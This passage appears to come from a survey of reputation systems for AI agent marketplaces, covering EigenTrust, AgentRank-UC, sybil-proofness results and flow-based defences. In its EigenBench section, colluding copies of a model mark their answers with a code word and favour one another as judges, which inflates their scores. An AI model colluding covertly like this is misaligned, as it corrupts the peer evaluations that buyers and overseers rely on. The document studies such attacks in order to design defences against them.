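| 1 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.424 | 0.272 | 0.272 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.552 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.109 |
| Final | 0.510 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.082 |

The final scores also follow from simple algebra. Once the numbers stop changing,

*t*(B) = 0.8 × ½ × *t*(A) = 0.4 *t*(A)

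*t*(C) = 0.8 × ½ × *t*(A) = 0.4 *t*(A)

*t*(X) = 0.8 × ½ × *t*(C) = 0.16 *t*(A)

The four scores add up to one, so 1.96 *t*(A) = 1 and *t*(A) = 0.510. The others follow.

B and X each have one endorsement, worth half of its endorser's budget. B scores two and a half times as much as X because A has two and a half times C's standing. If C had endorsed only X, X would have scored 0.151. An agent with no endorsements scores zero unless it is a seed. This was a design goal, because it means a party with a bad record gains nothing by returning as a newcomer. X could still try to raise its score by trading endorsements with its own fake identities.

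With *a* = 0.5, A's score rises to 0.64 and X's falls to 0.04. The choice of *a* is a trade-off because returning more weight to the seeds leaves less for colluding groups, but also less for honest agents that the seeds don't know well.

X's score of 0.082 is its share of the network's trust, not its success rate. The tile company's agent needs a 90% chance of a correct contract. It can use EigenTrust to decide to try B before X, but not to determine whether either meets that standard.

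Scores also depend on who chooses the seeds. Kamvar and colleagues suggest using very few, such as the network's designers, and warn that a seed belonging to a malicious group would compromise the results. They leave how to choose them to later research. To prevent parties from reporting their own scores, they use a hash function to pick several other parties to compute each score, and a majority vote settles any disagreement. In their simulations, EigenTrust greatly reduced the number of bad downloads even when up to 70% of the parties belonged to a malicious group. But shared files are easy to rate, because anyone who opens a decoy can tell that it is one.

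### Weighting by task and by results

A single score for all kinds of work would let Northgate's product labels count towards contracts. In *Internet 3.0*, Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025) propose AgentRank-UC, a ranking for AI agents that can run separately for each type of task. Agents that hire others send regular reports to a marketplace. For each seller and type of task, a report gives the number of jobs and successes and the totals for quality, delay, cost and risk. Reports gradually lose weight as they age, and Krishanamachari and Rajesh recommend a half-life of one to seven days.

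The marketplace builds two matrices from the reports. *P* records how each buyer divides its jobs among sellers, and *Q* also takes account of how well the jobs went. It then runs a calculation like EigenTrust's on each:

*x* = (1 − *a*) *P*ᵀ*x* + *a* *v*

*y* = (1 − *a*) *Q*ᵀ*y* + *a* *w*

Here *x* is the list of usage scores and *y* the list of competence scores. (The two calculations may use different values of *a*.) The lists *v* and *w* do the work of the seeds, but they give every agent some share, with more for verified agents if the marketplace wishes. An agent's final score is proportional to

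*x*ᵐ · *y*¹⁻ᵐ,

where *m* is between 0 and 1 and sets the balance between usage and competence.

Multiplying the scores penalises agents that are strong on only one of them. With *m* at one half, a popular agent with a usage score of 0.16 and a competence score of only 0.01 gets 0.04 before the final rescaling. An agent with 0.05 on both gets 0.05 and ranks higher. A simple average would rank the popular agent first, with 0.085 against 0.05.

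This helps the tile company only if the task types are narrow enough. Krishanamachari and Rajesh give "translation: human languages" as an example of a type, but that type would put Northgate's labels and Tarn's contracts in the same ranking.

They tested the method against collusion in a simulation. A clique of five to ten mediocre agents hired each other as often as possible to look popular. After 36 rounds, Krishanamachari and Rajesh measured the clique's share of the total score and the true competence of the ten best-ranked agents outside it. The ranges cover three types of task:

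| Ranking method | Clique's share of the score | True competence of the top ten outside the clique |
|---|---|---|
| Usage only | 0.14 to 0.17 | 0.77 to 0.83 |
| AgentRank-UC | 0.11 to 0.12 | 0.81 to 0.85 |
| Competence only | 0.08 to 0.09 | 0.82 to 0.86 |
| Plain success rate | 0.06 to 0.07 | 0.87 to 0.88 |

AgentRank-UC did better than a ranking by popularity, but adding popularity to competence made the clique stronger. If this experiment had 100 agents, as the earlier ones did, an equal split would have given the clique between 0.05 and 0.10, so it still got more than an equal share under AgentRank-UC.

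The simulation also recorded failures between members of the clique, because it drew the outcome of each job from the seller's true ability. Real colluders would report only successes, which would inflate the competence scores as well. The plain success rate came first because it works very well when nobody lies, as in this simulation. Krishanamachari and Rajesh recognise false reports as a threat. They propose auditing 1% to 5% of the records and letting sellers confirm how many jobs they received, but a colluding seller would confirm a false count.

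They also prove that a clique whose members hire each other can't raise its total usage score above (1 − *a*) plus *a* times its share of *v*. With *a* = 0.2 and a clique that holds 5% of *v*, the limit is 0.81, so the proof doesn't rule out the clique taking about four fifths of all usage weight. A second proof shows that the clique's combined score stays below one, but it assumes that collusion doesn't change the competence scores.

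### Is a good performer a good judge?

EigenTrust and AgentRank-UC both give more weight to ratings from agents that do good work. Kamvar and colleagues justify this by arguing that parties who are honest about the files they provide are likely to be honest in their ratings too. This is plausible for file sharing, where rating takes honesty and hardly any skill, but judging a Polish translation also requires knowing Polish. Even in file sharing, a patient attacker could supply good files for months to gain standing and then use it to praise decoys.

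*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this from language models. It had models judge one another and used EigenTrust to combine their verdicts. In the main experiment, eight models answered questions from a Reddit forum and also served as judges. A judge received two anonymous answers and a list of criteria for a trait such as kindness. It commented on each answer, then chose the better one or declared a tie. Judges saw each pair in both orders, and if a judge reversed its choice when the order changed, the result counted as a tie.

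From about 30,000 such comparisons, Chang and colleagues estimated how often each judge would pick each model's answer as the best. These estimates form the matrix. The basic version of EigenBench has no seeds. The method's premise is that a model that shows more of a trait also judges it better. Chang and colleagues doubt this always holds. They think that kind models are probably better at judging kindness, but that plainspoken models may be no better at judging plainspokenness.

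There is no answer key for kindness, so they also tested the method on GPQA, 448 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Fifteen models answered, and the judges chose between pairs of answers without knowing which was correct. The resulting ranking was close to the true one, differing by 12 swaps of neighbouring models, compared with about 52 for a random ranking. Grok 3 Mini, the best model on the test, came third, and the three weakest models came last in the correct order.

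The models could therefore rank each other's knowledge without an answer key, but this barely tests whether good performers deserve extra weight. Equal votes would have given each model 6.7% of the total weight. EigenBench gave the top model 7.6% and the bottom one 4.8%, and it gave the top five 37% together, compared with 33% under equal votes. These weights are so close to equal that an unweighted vote would probably have produced much the same ranking. GPQA is also a favourable test for giving good performers extra weight, because choosing between two answers to a physics question takes the same knowledge as answering it.

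The premise is thus most plausible when the judge does the same kind of work as the agent it judges. A good translator of Polish contracts can probably assess another one, if it is willing to be fair to a competitor. But EigenTrust would give as much weight to a law firm's agent that earned the same standing by drafting English contracts. PGP's separate setting for introducers handles this better, but a person has to set it. A marketplace could instead score endorsers by how well the agents they recommended later performed, although this score would take time to build.

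The models' ratings of one another differed from their ratings of themselves. When Chang and colleagues had the eight models rate their own kindness from 1 to 7, Grok 4 gave itself a perfect score, but its peers ranked it sixth. Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest score of the eight, and its peers ranked it third. Agent Cards are also self-descriptions, so a buyer has reason to prefer other agents' assessments.

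Peer judgement works only while the judges are independent. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues started with three ordinary versions of one model and added up to five colluding copies. They told the copies to include the word "plebeian" in their answers and to prefer any answer that contained it. The names were hidden, but the copies could recognise each other's answers by the word, and their scores rose quickly as their number grew. Their scores might have risen further if they had always followed the instruction to favour each other. Chang and colleagues expect a more forceful prompt to let such copies dominate the ranking once they are a majority.

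One variant of EigenBench gives part of the weight in each round to ratings by people, much as EigenTrust gives it to the seeds. That would limit the colluders' share, but it would require paying people to judge.

### Does standing compound?

Critics often object that scores of this kind favour whoever came first. A lead grows because buyers use the scores to choose sellers, and the chosen sellers then collect more ratings. The formula alone doesn't make a lead grow, because the scores change only when the ratings do.

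How fast this happens depends on how buyers choose. Suppose an established translator has 90 endorsements, a newcomer has 10, and each job earns one more endorsement. If buyers divide the next 100 jobs in proportion to endorsements, the totals become 180 and 20, and the established translator keeps its 90% share. If every buyer picks the leader, the totals become 190 and 10, and the share rises to 95%. AI agents that always hire the top result would produce the second outcome, even if the newcomer were better.

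EigenTrust's way of counting ratings adds to the advantage. It subtracts bad experiences from good ones, so a buyer that has received 90 good files from one party and nine from another gives the first ten times the weight, although neither has ever failed. AgentRank-UC multiplies a measure of quality by the number of jobs. If only success rates matter and their weight is one, that measure is −ln(1 − success rate) before any smoothing, which gives 2.3 for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and 4.6 for one that succeeds 99% of the time. A seller with a 90% success rate can therefore gain as much from doubling its jobs as from cutting its failures to a tenth. Krishanamachari and Rajesh chose this measure to keep volume from dominating, but volume still has a large effect, even on the score that is supposed to measure competence.

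To help newcomers, each agent gets a minimum score from *v* and *w*, and buyers in the simulation sometimes tried a seller at random. When a strong newcomer joined in the 18th of 40 rounds, it rose gradually if all agents had equal starting shares, and faster if newcomers got a small bonus. Letting old reports fade also helps when an established agent gets worse. In a test where a popular agent suddenly lost competence, it fell in the ranking sooner when reports lost half their weight every four rounds rather than every 16. Fading does less for a newcomer that nobody hires, because such an agent has no recent reports either.

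EigenBench avoids most of this problem by testing models directly. The models answer questions from the same set, and the judges don't know whose answers they are reading, so a model gains nothing from past popularity. A marketplace could do something similar by sending the same sample contract to established and new translators and hiding their names from the judges. It would have to pay for the extra translations and find judges who can read both languages.

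A guaranteed minimum score takes fewer resources, but every new identity receives it, including fake ones. If a marketplace divides the starting shares equally among identities, an operator with fifty identities gets fifty shares.

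## Why fake identities can inflate a shared score

EigenTrust gives starting weight only to its seeds, so a new fake identity begins at zero. Its owner can still gain from it, as the four-agent network shows. In that network, A is the only seed, *a* is 0.2, and only C endorses X.

Now X secretly creates a second identity, Y. X endorses only Y, and Y endorses only X. The equations for B and C stay as they were, and those for X and Y are new:

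*t*(B) = *t*(C) = 0.4 *t*(A)

*t*(X) = 0.8 × (½ *t*(C) + *t*(Y)) = 0.16 *t*(A) + 0.8 *t*(Y)

*t*(Y) = 0.8 *t*(X)

Substituting the last line into the one above it gives *t*(X) = 0.16 *t*(A) + 0.64 *t*(X). Then 0.36 *t*(X) = 0.16 *t*(A), so *t*(X) ≈ 0.444 *t*(A) and *t*(Y) ≈ 0.356 *t*(A). The five scores add to one, so 2.6 *t*(A) = 1.

| Agent | Score without Y | Score with Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.510 | 0.385 |
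| B | 0.204 | 0.154 |
| C | 0.204 | 0.154 |
| X | 0.082 | 0.171 |
| Y | – | 0.137 |

X has doubled its score and passed B and C. B has lost a quarter of its score, although nobody's opinion of B has changed. The weight that C sends to X used to return to A after one step. Now it circulates between X and Y, and only a fifth of it goes back to the seed in each round.

Adding more fakes of the same kind doesn't raise X's score. Suppose X has *n* of them and endorses them all equally, and each endorses only X. Each then scores 0.8 *t*(X) / *n*. Together they have 0.8 *t*(X), the same as Y had alone, and they send it all to X, so the equation for X doesn't change. With ten fakes, X still scores 0.171, and each fake scores 0.014.

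The limit comes from the weight that enters the group from outside. Let *I* be that weight in each round and *S* the group's combined score. The group can keep at most 80% of what it already has, so

*S* ≤ *I* + 0.8 *S*, which is the same as *S* ≤ 5 *I*.

Here *I* comes entirely from C's endorsement of X. An endorsement from an honest party to one that an attacker controls is called a boundary link. This one brings in 0.0615 per round, and X and Y together score 0.308, five times as much. In general, their combined score is 1/*a* times *I*. With *a* at 0.5, creating Y would raise X's score only from 0.040 to 0.051, still far below B's 0.154.

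This protection depends on the seeds, and a system that gives every new identity a share of the starting weight loses it.

### Scores that ignore who is who

Many scores have no seeds. A count of endorsements treats every party alike, and so does the basic form of PageRank, the method that Google first used to rank web pages. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no useful score of this kind can resist fake identities. The theorem needs four definitions:

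- A reputation function takes a network of endorsements and gives each party a number.
- The function is symmetric if it depends only on the shape of the network. If two parties swap names and keep their links, their scores stay with the links.
- It is non-trivial if, in at least one network, it gives two parties different scores.
- It is rank-sybilproof if nobody can use fake identities to draw level with, or overtake, a party that ranked higher.

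The theorem is that no non-trivial symmetric function is rank-sybilproof. A copying argument shows why:

1. Since the function is non-trivial, some network contains a party W that scores higher than another party V. Let V be the attacker.
2. V creates a fake counterpart for every party in the network, including itself, and copies every endorsement among them. No honest party has to endorse any of the fakes.
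3. The network now has two identical halves. Exchanging every party with its counterpart leaves the shape as it was.
4. A symmetric function must therefore give W and W's counterpart the same score.
5. V controls W's counterpart. It used to rank below W, and now one of its identities ties with W.

A tie is enough to do harm, because a buyer who picks at random between the two leaders hires the fake half the time. If V makes nine copies of the network, the buyer hires a fake nine times in ten. At two cents per identity, copying a network of 10,000 agents once costs $200. Limiting the number of fakes wouldn't fix the function. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which every symmetric function fails even if the attacker may add only one identity.

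EigenTrust isn't symmetric, because it treats A differently from everyone else. If X copied the whole four-agent network, the false A would not be a seed, so no weight would reach the copy and every fake in it would score zero. EigenTrust defeats the copying attack but failed against Y, which shows that giving some party a special role, though necessary for resisting fakes, isn't sufficient.

### Scores from one party's viewpoint

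Cheng and Friedman also gave conditions under which fake identities don't help. The conditions apply to a family of scores computed by following paths or flows of trust outward from one chosen party.

PathRank, the easiest to check, ranks parties by the shortest path from the starting party, with stronger endorsements counting as shorter links. Suppose the tile company's agent is the starting party. Any path from it to X's fakes has to pass through an endorsement that X received from an honest party, so no fake can be closer than X was. X might also withdraw its own endorsements to push a rival down, but this affects only rivals whose shortest path runs through X, and they are already farther away than X. Loiseau therefore lists PathRank as rank-sybilproof, and also as value-sybilproof, meaning that no identity of the attacker can get a higher score than the attacker had alone.

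Another score in this family uses maximum flow, the most trust that can pass from the starting party without exceeding the capacity of any link. Loiseau says that it is value-sybilproof but not rank-sybilproof, while Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, call it both, arguing that no fake can score more than its creator. A small example supports Loiseau. Suppose the starting party has links of capacity 3 to X and 2 to Z, and X has a link of capacity 2 to Z. Z scores 4 and X scores 3. If X cuts its link to Z, Z drops to 2 and X moves ahead, although X's own score is still 3.

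A drawback of computing scores from each buyer's viewpoint is that two buyers may see different scores for the same seller, and a seller with no path from the buyer gets no score. A registry could publish a single list computed from one starting party, but everyone who used the list would then be relying on that party.

The "sybilproof" property also has a gap here, because maximum flow measures each identity separately. If X scores 3, it can create a thousand fakes that also score 3. This does little harm to a buyer who needs one translator, but it matters a great deal if every identity with a score of 3 is entitled to something, such as a free trial or a small loan.

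### Systems that count work

File-sharing networks have this problem because a member with a good score gets files from the others without paying. *Accounting Mechanisms for Distributed Work Systems* (Seuken, Tang and Parkes, 2010) studies scores that estimate how much work each member has done for the others minus how much it has received. Only the two members involved can observe the work, so the scores rest on voluntary reports. A member that reports that another did work for it also admits to having received that work.

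Suppose Calder, Northgate and Tarn belong to a pool of agents that proofread for one another without payment. When Calder has time to spare, it proofreads for whichever requester has the highest score from its point of view. Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, made four assumptions about such a score:

- *Disconnected members don't matter.* Adding a member who has neither done nor received any work changes nobody's score.
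- *Names don't matter.* If members other than Calder swap names, their scores stay with the work.
- *One report can be enough.* In at least one situation, a single report from a member Calder has dealt with lifts a complete stranger above the default score.
- *False reports don't pay.* A member who wants work can't raise its own score, or lower a competitor's, by lying.

Seuken and Parkes concluded from these assumptions that an attacker can always get work for nothing. In the example, Northgate has already proofread ten pages for Calder. Tarn, a stranger to Calder, proofreads ten pages for Northgate, and Northgate reports this work. Tarn's score rises by the third assumption, and Seuken and Parkes suppose that it rises enough for Calder to help Tarn.

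Northgate creates a fake member called Southgate. The first assumption implies that this changes nothing. Tarn and Southgate looked identical to Calder before any report about them. The second assumption therefore implies that the same report must have the same effect for Southgate as for Tarn. Northgate reports ten pages of proofreading that never took place, and Calder works for Southgate. When Southgate has used up its score, Northgate can create another fake.

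The fourth assumption protects only against lies that help the liar's own name, so it doesn't rule this out. Seuken, Tang and Parkes had satisfied it with a rule called Drop-Edge, which ignores reports from anyone currently asking for work. With 50 requesters in a network of 100,000 members, the rule keeps on average more than 99.95% of the net work on record. But Northgate isn't asking for work when Southgate is, so the rule counts Northgate's report.

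Seuken and Parkes also considered requiring several reports before a score can move. Their method recalculates each score with every possible group of up to *K* members removed and keeps the lowest result. An attacker with no more than *K* fakes then can't get unlimited free work, provided that each member's influence on other scores depends on the work it has actually done. They suggest *K* = 2 for a network where a user has one internet address at home and one at work and would find a third expensive. In a network of 1,000 members, that means trying about 500,000 groups. The method also leaves out honest newcomers who have worked for only one or two others, and an operator who can copy an agent for two cents would soon have more fakes than any practical *K* covers.

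### What the attack costs

Stannat and colleagues found a flaw in the 2011 proof. The proof treats the attack as taking no work because the false report takes none. But Northgate's report counted only because Northgate had earlier proofread ten pages for Calder. If Southgate gets ten pages proofread in return, the attacker has proofread as many pages as it has had proofread. Stannat and colleagues wrote to Seuken and Parkes, who agreed.

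The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of attack. An attack is strongly beneficial if it is free or if

(work the attacker and its fakes receive) / (work they do)

grows without limit as the attack gets larger. It is weakly beneficial if the attacker gains but the ratio stays below some fixed number. With its true cost included, the attack in the 2011 proof is weakly beneficial at best.

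The impossibility returns if we also assume that adding a second fake doesn't lower the score of the first. Northgate could then create a hundred fakes, each with a false report of ten pages, and receive 1,000 pages based on the ten it did for Calder. The ratio is 100, and it rises with the number of fakes. Stannat and colleagues point out that existing systems satisfy this assumption, including BarterCast, a maximum-flow score for file sharing.

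Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, had already reached a similar conclusion in a different way. Their revised definition counts the attacker's earlier work, and they replaced the assumption about single reports with one about transitive trust, which means that if Calder trusts Northgate and Northgate trusts Tarn, Calder should trust Tarn to some degree. In the strong form of this assumption, once Northgate has done enough for Calder, Calder will do at least one page for every newcomer who has done enough for Northgate, however many there are. They proved that the strong form always permits a strongly beneficial attack if members can't gain from false reports and the score ignores names and disconnected members.

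The weak form guarantees help to only one such newcomer, so a defence is still possible. In the version of Drop-Edge that Seuken and Parkes built for this purpose, Calder keeps a balance for Northgate. The balance rises by one for each page Northgate proofreads for Calder and falls by one for each page Calder proofreads because of Northgate's reports. When it reaches zero, Northgate's reports no longer help anyone.

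Northgate can still gain from its fakes. The balance limits what they receive, but Northgate's own score still rests on the ten pages it really did. If no rival scores higher, the fakes can use up the balance of ten and Northgate can then claim ten pages for itself, twenty in all. Seuken and Parkes proved that some gain of this sort is unavoidable as long as the score has even weak transitive trust and agents can't benefit from false reports.

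They also showed that giving up either property removes the gain. A stricter version of Drop-Edge deducts the newcomers' pages from Northgate's own credit, so Northgate and its fakes get no more than ten pages between them. But Northgate now loses credit by reporting Tarn's genuine work and does better to keep quiet. The alternative is to ignore all reports and give every member the same score, which makes the score useless. (It might not even stop fakes in practice. If Calder chose at random among equal scores, an operator with fifty identities in the queue would usually be the one it helped.)

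For endorsements among AI agents, the stricter version is probably more promising because its drawback is easier to fix. A marketplace could pay endorsers for useful recommendations to make up for the credit they risk. Seuken and Parkes compare the problem with credit networks, in which a member who vouches for another promises to cover its debts. Vouching for one's own fake is then pointless, since the same operator would have to cover the fake's debts. But they note that such networks assume members trust one another before they start trading, which isn't true of strangers.

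### Preventing, detecting and bounding

PathRank prevents fakes from improving a seller's rank, at least from one buyer's viewpoint. Other defences try to detect and remove the fakes, or limit what their owner gains from those that get through.

Detecting fake identities from endorsements alone runs into the same difficulty as a symmetric score. X and Y endorse only each other, but two honest translators who always share their work might do the same. A false accusation would shut out a genuine newcomer. *Communities, Random Walks, and Social Sybil Defense* (Alvisi et al.) proposes letting a party request a list of honest members, of whatever size it needs, instead of sorting every identity into honest or fake. The amount of computation depends on the length of that list rather than the size of the network. The tile company's agent needs perhaps ten reliable translators, so it has no reason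 to classify the rest.

Stannat and colleagues worked out conditions for a bound. They compare the total score of all the attacker's identities with what the attacker would score if it merged them into one. In the four-agent network, with scores from the seed's viewpoint, X and Y together have 0.308 and the merged agent would have 0.082, so the ratio is 3.8. A score limits this ratio if it meets requirements such as these:

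- Fakes that the attacker creates side by side have no more in total than one fake would have alone.
- The total score of a chain of fakes, each vouching for the next, stays finite however long the chain gets.
- Nobody has a positive score without a path of real work or trust from the party doing the scoring.

Scores based on a random walk, such as EigenTrust's, often have the first two properties. Ten fakes in Y's place had to share Y's score. The rule also disadvantages honest parties, because it doesn't distinguish them from fakes. If C endorsed five excellent newcomers instead of one, each would get a fifth of the weight.

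A bound on scores may also be a poor guide to how much business the attacker wins. Stannat and colleagues give the example of personalised PageRank, a version of PageRank that starts from one party. Its scores cannot add up to more than one, so no attack can make them grow without limit. Yet an attacker with a single fake can still obtain unlimited work by giving very heavy weights to the links between the two. In the four-agent network, if buyers divided 1,000 jobs among all the agents in proportion to their scores, creating Y would raise the attacker's share from 82 jobs to 308. If buyers always hired the highest scorer among B, C and X, creating Y would take X from no jobs to all 1,000.

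One way around this is to bound the buyers' losses directly. In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) observes that many existing systems rely on secret algorithms, avoiding high stakes, or side information about who is malicious. Christiano instead proposes a protocol that provably limits the damage each malicious user can do, even when the honest users know little about one another.

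The impossibility theorems above all concern scores that rely only on the network and its members' reports, so they don't apply to systems that charge for identities, check who owns them or name some trusted parties in advance. Some outside help seems hard to avoid. Stokkink et al. set out axioms for reputation without a central authority, under which every member starts with no reputation and earns it by working. They found that in a strict version of this model nobody can do the first piece of work, so real systems have to relax it, for example by giving well-known identities some credit at the start.

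Even with a trusted starting point, a bound gives little protection if boundary links are easy to obtain. Suppose X does one small job well for B, and B then divides its endorsement equally between A and X. X's score rises from 0.171 to 0.261, and X and Y together hold 47% of the network's trust. Adding more fakes like Y could not have produced this increase without B's endorsement, but an agent that endorses every seller who completes a job would have given that endorsement in return for a single product label.

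## Limiting trust to what honest parties have extended

An endorser can cap what it risks on another party by attaching a limit to its endorsement, in dollars, votes or some other unit. A buyer then trusts a stranger only as far as the limits on the endorsements connecting them allow. An attacker endorsed by an honest party gains nothing by creating more identities, because the limit on that endorsement stays the same.

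Suppose the tile company's agent has extended 15 units of trust to Calder and 25 to Ames, another honest agent. Calder and Ames have each extended 10 to Northgate. Northgate has created four fake identities and set the links among them to 1,000 each, much as in an example from *AgentValve*.

The maximum flow from the buyer to Northgate's group is the most trust that these limits let through. A program can find it by choosing a path with room, sending as much trust as the link with the least room allows, subtracting that amount from every link on the path and repeating. It may also reroute trust it sent earlier if that makes room for more. The paths through Calder and Ames carry 10 each. No path has room after that, so the maximum flow is 20.

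A cut is a set of links whose removal would separate the buyer from the group. All the flow has to cross every cut, so it can't exceed the capacity of any of them. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the maximum flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut. Here the smallest cut is the two boundary links, which have a total capacity of 20. If the tile company had extended only 6 to Calder, that capacity would be 16. Northgate can't increase the maximum flow by adding ten thousand fakes or raising its internal links to a million, because neither changes the capacity of the boundary links.

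The fakes must also share the 20. If a buyer calculates the flow to each identity separately, each fake can receive up to the full 20. Some systems prevent this by calculating the flow to all identities at once, and others by deducting trust as buyers use it.

### Admitting members and counting votes

Levien and Aiken (1998), in *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, used network flow to decide whether to accept a public key, and their method resisted attack as well as is theoretically possible. Levien (2002), in *Attack resistant trust metrics*, argued that even the best possible resistance is weak if a system judges each identity separately. An attacker can find the accepted member with the fewest endorsers, take over those endorsers' accounts and have them endorse a fake instead. The network keeps the same shape, so the system has to accept the fake. The captured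 accounts can then do the same for any number of other fakes.

Levien's alternative, which ran on Advogato, a website for free-software developers, judges everyone together:

1. Each member gets a capacity, which is smaller the farther the member is from the seed.
2. A member uses one unit for its own admission and can pass the rest to the members it endorses.
3. The site computes the maximum flow from the seed to a common end point, which each member can reach through a link of capacity 1. It accepts the members whose unit gets through.

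A fooled member with capacity *c* can therefore admit at most *c* − 1 bad accounts, however many exist. The drawback is that members compete for places, so a new endorsement can displace an accepted member, although the total number accepted never falls.

After about 18 months, Advogato had more than 1,000 active members and very little spam. Levien calls this anecdotal evidence, and a site for programmers may not have attracted determined attackers. *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant* describes an attack that creates many fooled members with large capacities, so the attacker's gain grows with the square of the effort. A reader, Matt Brubeck, replied that Levien's proof holds if the attacker can only make fooled members endorse bad accounts. If fooled members can also endorse one another, those far from the seed may move closer to it and gain capacity.

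*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Rating* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) argues that Advogato also accepts too few people to serve as a voting system. The paper presents SumUp, which counts votes on online content. SumUp calculates the flow from a trusted vote collector to all voters at once, with one unit for each vote. If every link had a capacity of 1, an attacker could cast no more votes than it had boundary links. But honest votes would be blocked too, because the typical user of a site like YouTube or Flickr has only a few links. Raising every capacity equally would let through more honest votes, but also more of the attacker's.

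SumUp instead gives more capacity to links near the collector, where many honest votes have to pass. The collector hands out a fixed number of tickets, *C*, along its links. Each member keeps one ticket and divides the rest among its links leading farther out. A link's capacity is the number of tickets it received plus one. Once the tickets run out, every link has a capacity of 1, so an attacker out there gets one vote per boundary link. Averaged over random positions in a network of *n* members, the number is

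1 + O(*C* log *C* / *n*),

which is close to one when *C* is about √*n*. In simulations on real social networks, SumUp collected more than 80% of honest votes as long as no more than *C* people voted.

An attacker near the collector can get many more false votes counted. In one test, the collector happened to link directly to an attacker, and SumUp counted 350 false votes and only 45% of the honest ones. The collector then marked the false votes as bad. SumUp penalised every link on the path to each false voter, because if it penalised only the last link, the attacker could create another fake identity. The number of false votes fell sharply after one round and reached zero about 15 rounds later, while SumUp counted about 82% of honest votes.

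Tran and colleagues also ran SumUp on 137,480 articles that the news site Digg had marked as popular. For about 800 of them, SumUp could collect at most half of the votes. The researchers inspected 30 of these articles by hand and found signs of manipulation in 15, most often a large share of voters who had registered on the day the article appeared. They had no independent record of which votes were fake, so the result is suggestive but doesn't measure SumUp's accuracy.

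SybilGuard and SybilLimit are for networks with no central collector, where each member decides for itself whether to admit another. To decide, both members follow random routes along trust links. Routes from two honest members are likely to meet, but a fake's route can reach the honest network only through a boundary link. The number of fakes SybilLimit admits per boundary link grows with log *n*, where *n* is the number of honest members.

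This works only if honest members form one well-connected network, in which a short random route can end almost anywhere. SumUp's proof makes a similar assumption. Critics object that people often form close communities with few links between them, so routes seldom leave their own community and honest outsiders look like fakes. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, add that fakes can be detected only if they behave differently from honest members, which they don't always do. It looks doubtful that today's agents form one well-connected network. When *AgentValve* linked 1,055 owners of registered agents by their payments on Ethereum, the network split into 137 separate parts, the largest with 213 owners.

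### Setting trust aside for each purchase

Buyers usually care more about how much money fake accounts can take than about how many a system admits. One eBay seller created 260 accounts, gave them false praise and stole more than $717,000 from over 5,000 people. *Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011), which recounts the case, proposes a system that an online marketplace could run in the background. It links each pair of users by the total value of their successful transactions. Before a sale, it checks the maximum flow between the buyer and the seller. If the flow is less than the price, the marketplace can block the sale or require escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the goods arrive.

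Bazaar also counts sales in progress. Otherwise a seller with a good record could take a hundred payments before the first buyer noticed that nothing had arrived. When a sale begins, Bazaar deducts the price from the links on the paths it used. Good feedback restores the links and adds a new one between the buyer and the seller, while bad feedback makes the deduction permanent. A group of fraudsters can therefore steal no more than the value of its successful sales to honest users. Post and colleagues tested Bazaar on 90 days of eBay's British auctions in five categories and found that it would have flagged £164,000 of sales that later received negative feedback.

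*AgentValve* adapts this to AI agents that pay each other on a blockchain, with no marketplace operator. Its links have a direction, so trusting a seller doesn't make the seller trust the buyer. An agent looks for a route on an ordinary computer, and a program on the blockchain checks it, as in ERC-8107. If every link has enough room, the program makes the payment and reserves that amount of capacity in a single step, so two payments can't use the same capacity. What happens next depends on the buyer:

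| Buyer's feedback | Reserved capacity | Direct link from buyer to seller |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Released | Grows by the price |
| Neutral, or none before the deadline | Released | No change |
| Negative | Lost for good | No change |

Suppose the tile company's agent pays Tarn $5 through Calder. The program reserves $5 on the tile company's link to Calder and $5 on Calder's link to Tarn. If the work is good, both links recover and the tile company gains a direct $5 link to Tarn. If the work is bad, both links shrink by $5, so Calder has less room for other business because it trusted Tarn.

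*AgentValve* proves that, at any moment,

(money that honest agents could lose) ≤ (total capacity of all boundary links).

Every payment from an honest agent to an attacker must cross a boundary link and reserve its full price there. Unsettled payments and any further such payments the network could accept therefore cannot total more than the combined capacity of those links.

The bound limits losses at any one moment, not total losses over time. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline, the program releases the capacity and the attacker can use it again. With boundary links of $20, three unnoticed frauds of $20 would cost buyers $60. The bound also covers only the price of the service. If the tile company pays $150 for a translation and a mistake in it costs the company $1,800, AgentValve counts only the $150.

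*AgentValve* tested the bound on its network of Ethereum payments by treating five parts of the network as malicious and adding up to 10,000 fakes to each. It compared its method with two simple rules that let buyers spend more as a seller's feedback count or reported sales rose. All three methods set the same limit for one fake. With 10,000 fakes, the simple rules authorised 10,000 times as much spending, while AgentValve's limit didn't change, as the proof had guaranteed. The test therefore mainly confirms that the software follows the design.

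A malicious buyer could use the same rules to damage honest agents, by routing payments through them and then complaining. *AgentValve* limits this by giving an attacker a link into the honest network only when it pays an honest seller and approves the work, and by allowing at most *H* links in each route. Say *H* is 6 and the attacker has paid an honest seller $10. The attacker can then pay $10 to one of its own fake agents through that seller and give negative feedback. The route has one link into the honest network, four between honest agents and one back out. The attacker loses its $10 link, but honest agents lose $40 of capacity among themselves. The proof limits the damage in general to *H* − 1 times what the attacker has paid to honest agents, which is $50 here. The attacker's real cost could be lower than what it paid, since a seller might refund the $10 while the link remained.

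Losing a few links could seriously harm a sparse network. Removing the most central link from the Ethereum network disconnected 12% of the pairs that had a path between them. Removing 50 of the 1,628 links disconnected 51%. An attacker can also tie up capacity by repeatedly reserving a route and letting the deadline pass.

The same sparseness hinders honest trade. Only 1.8% of all possible pairs of agents had a path between them. Of 100 requests between such pairs, 44 exceeded what the network could carry, and AgentValve accepted 50 under generous limits on the routes. In a simulated network of 8,192 agents with six links each, it accepted every request under the same limits, so the method may work much better in a mature market.

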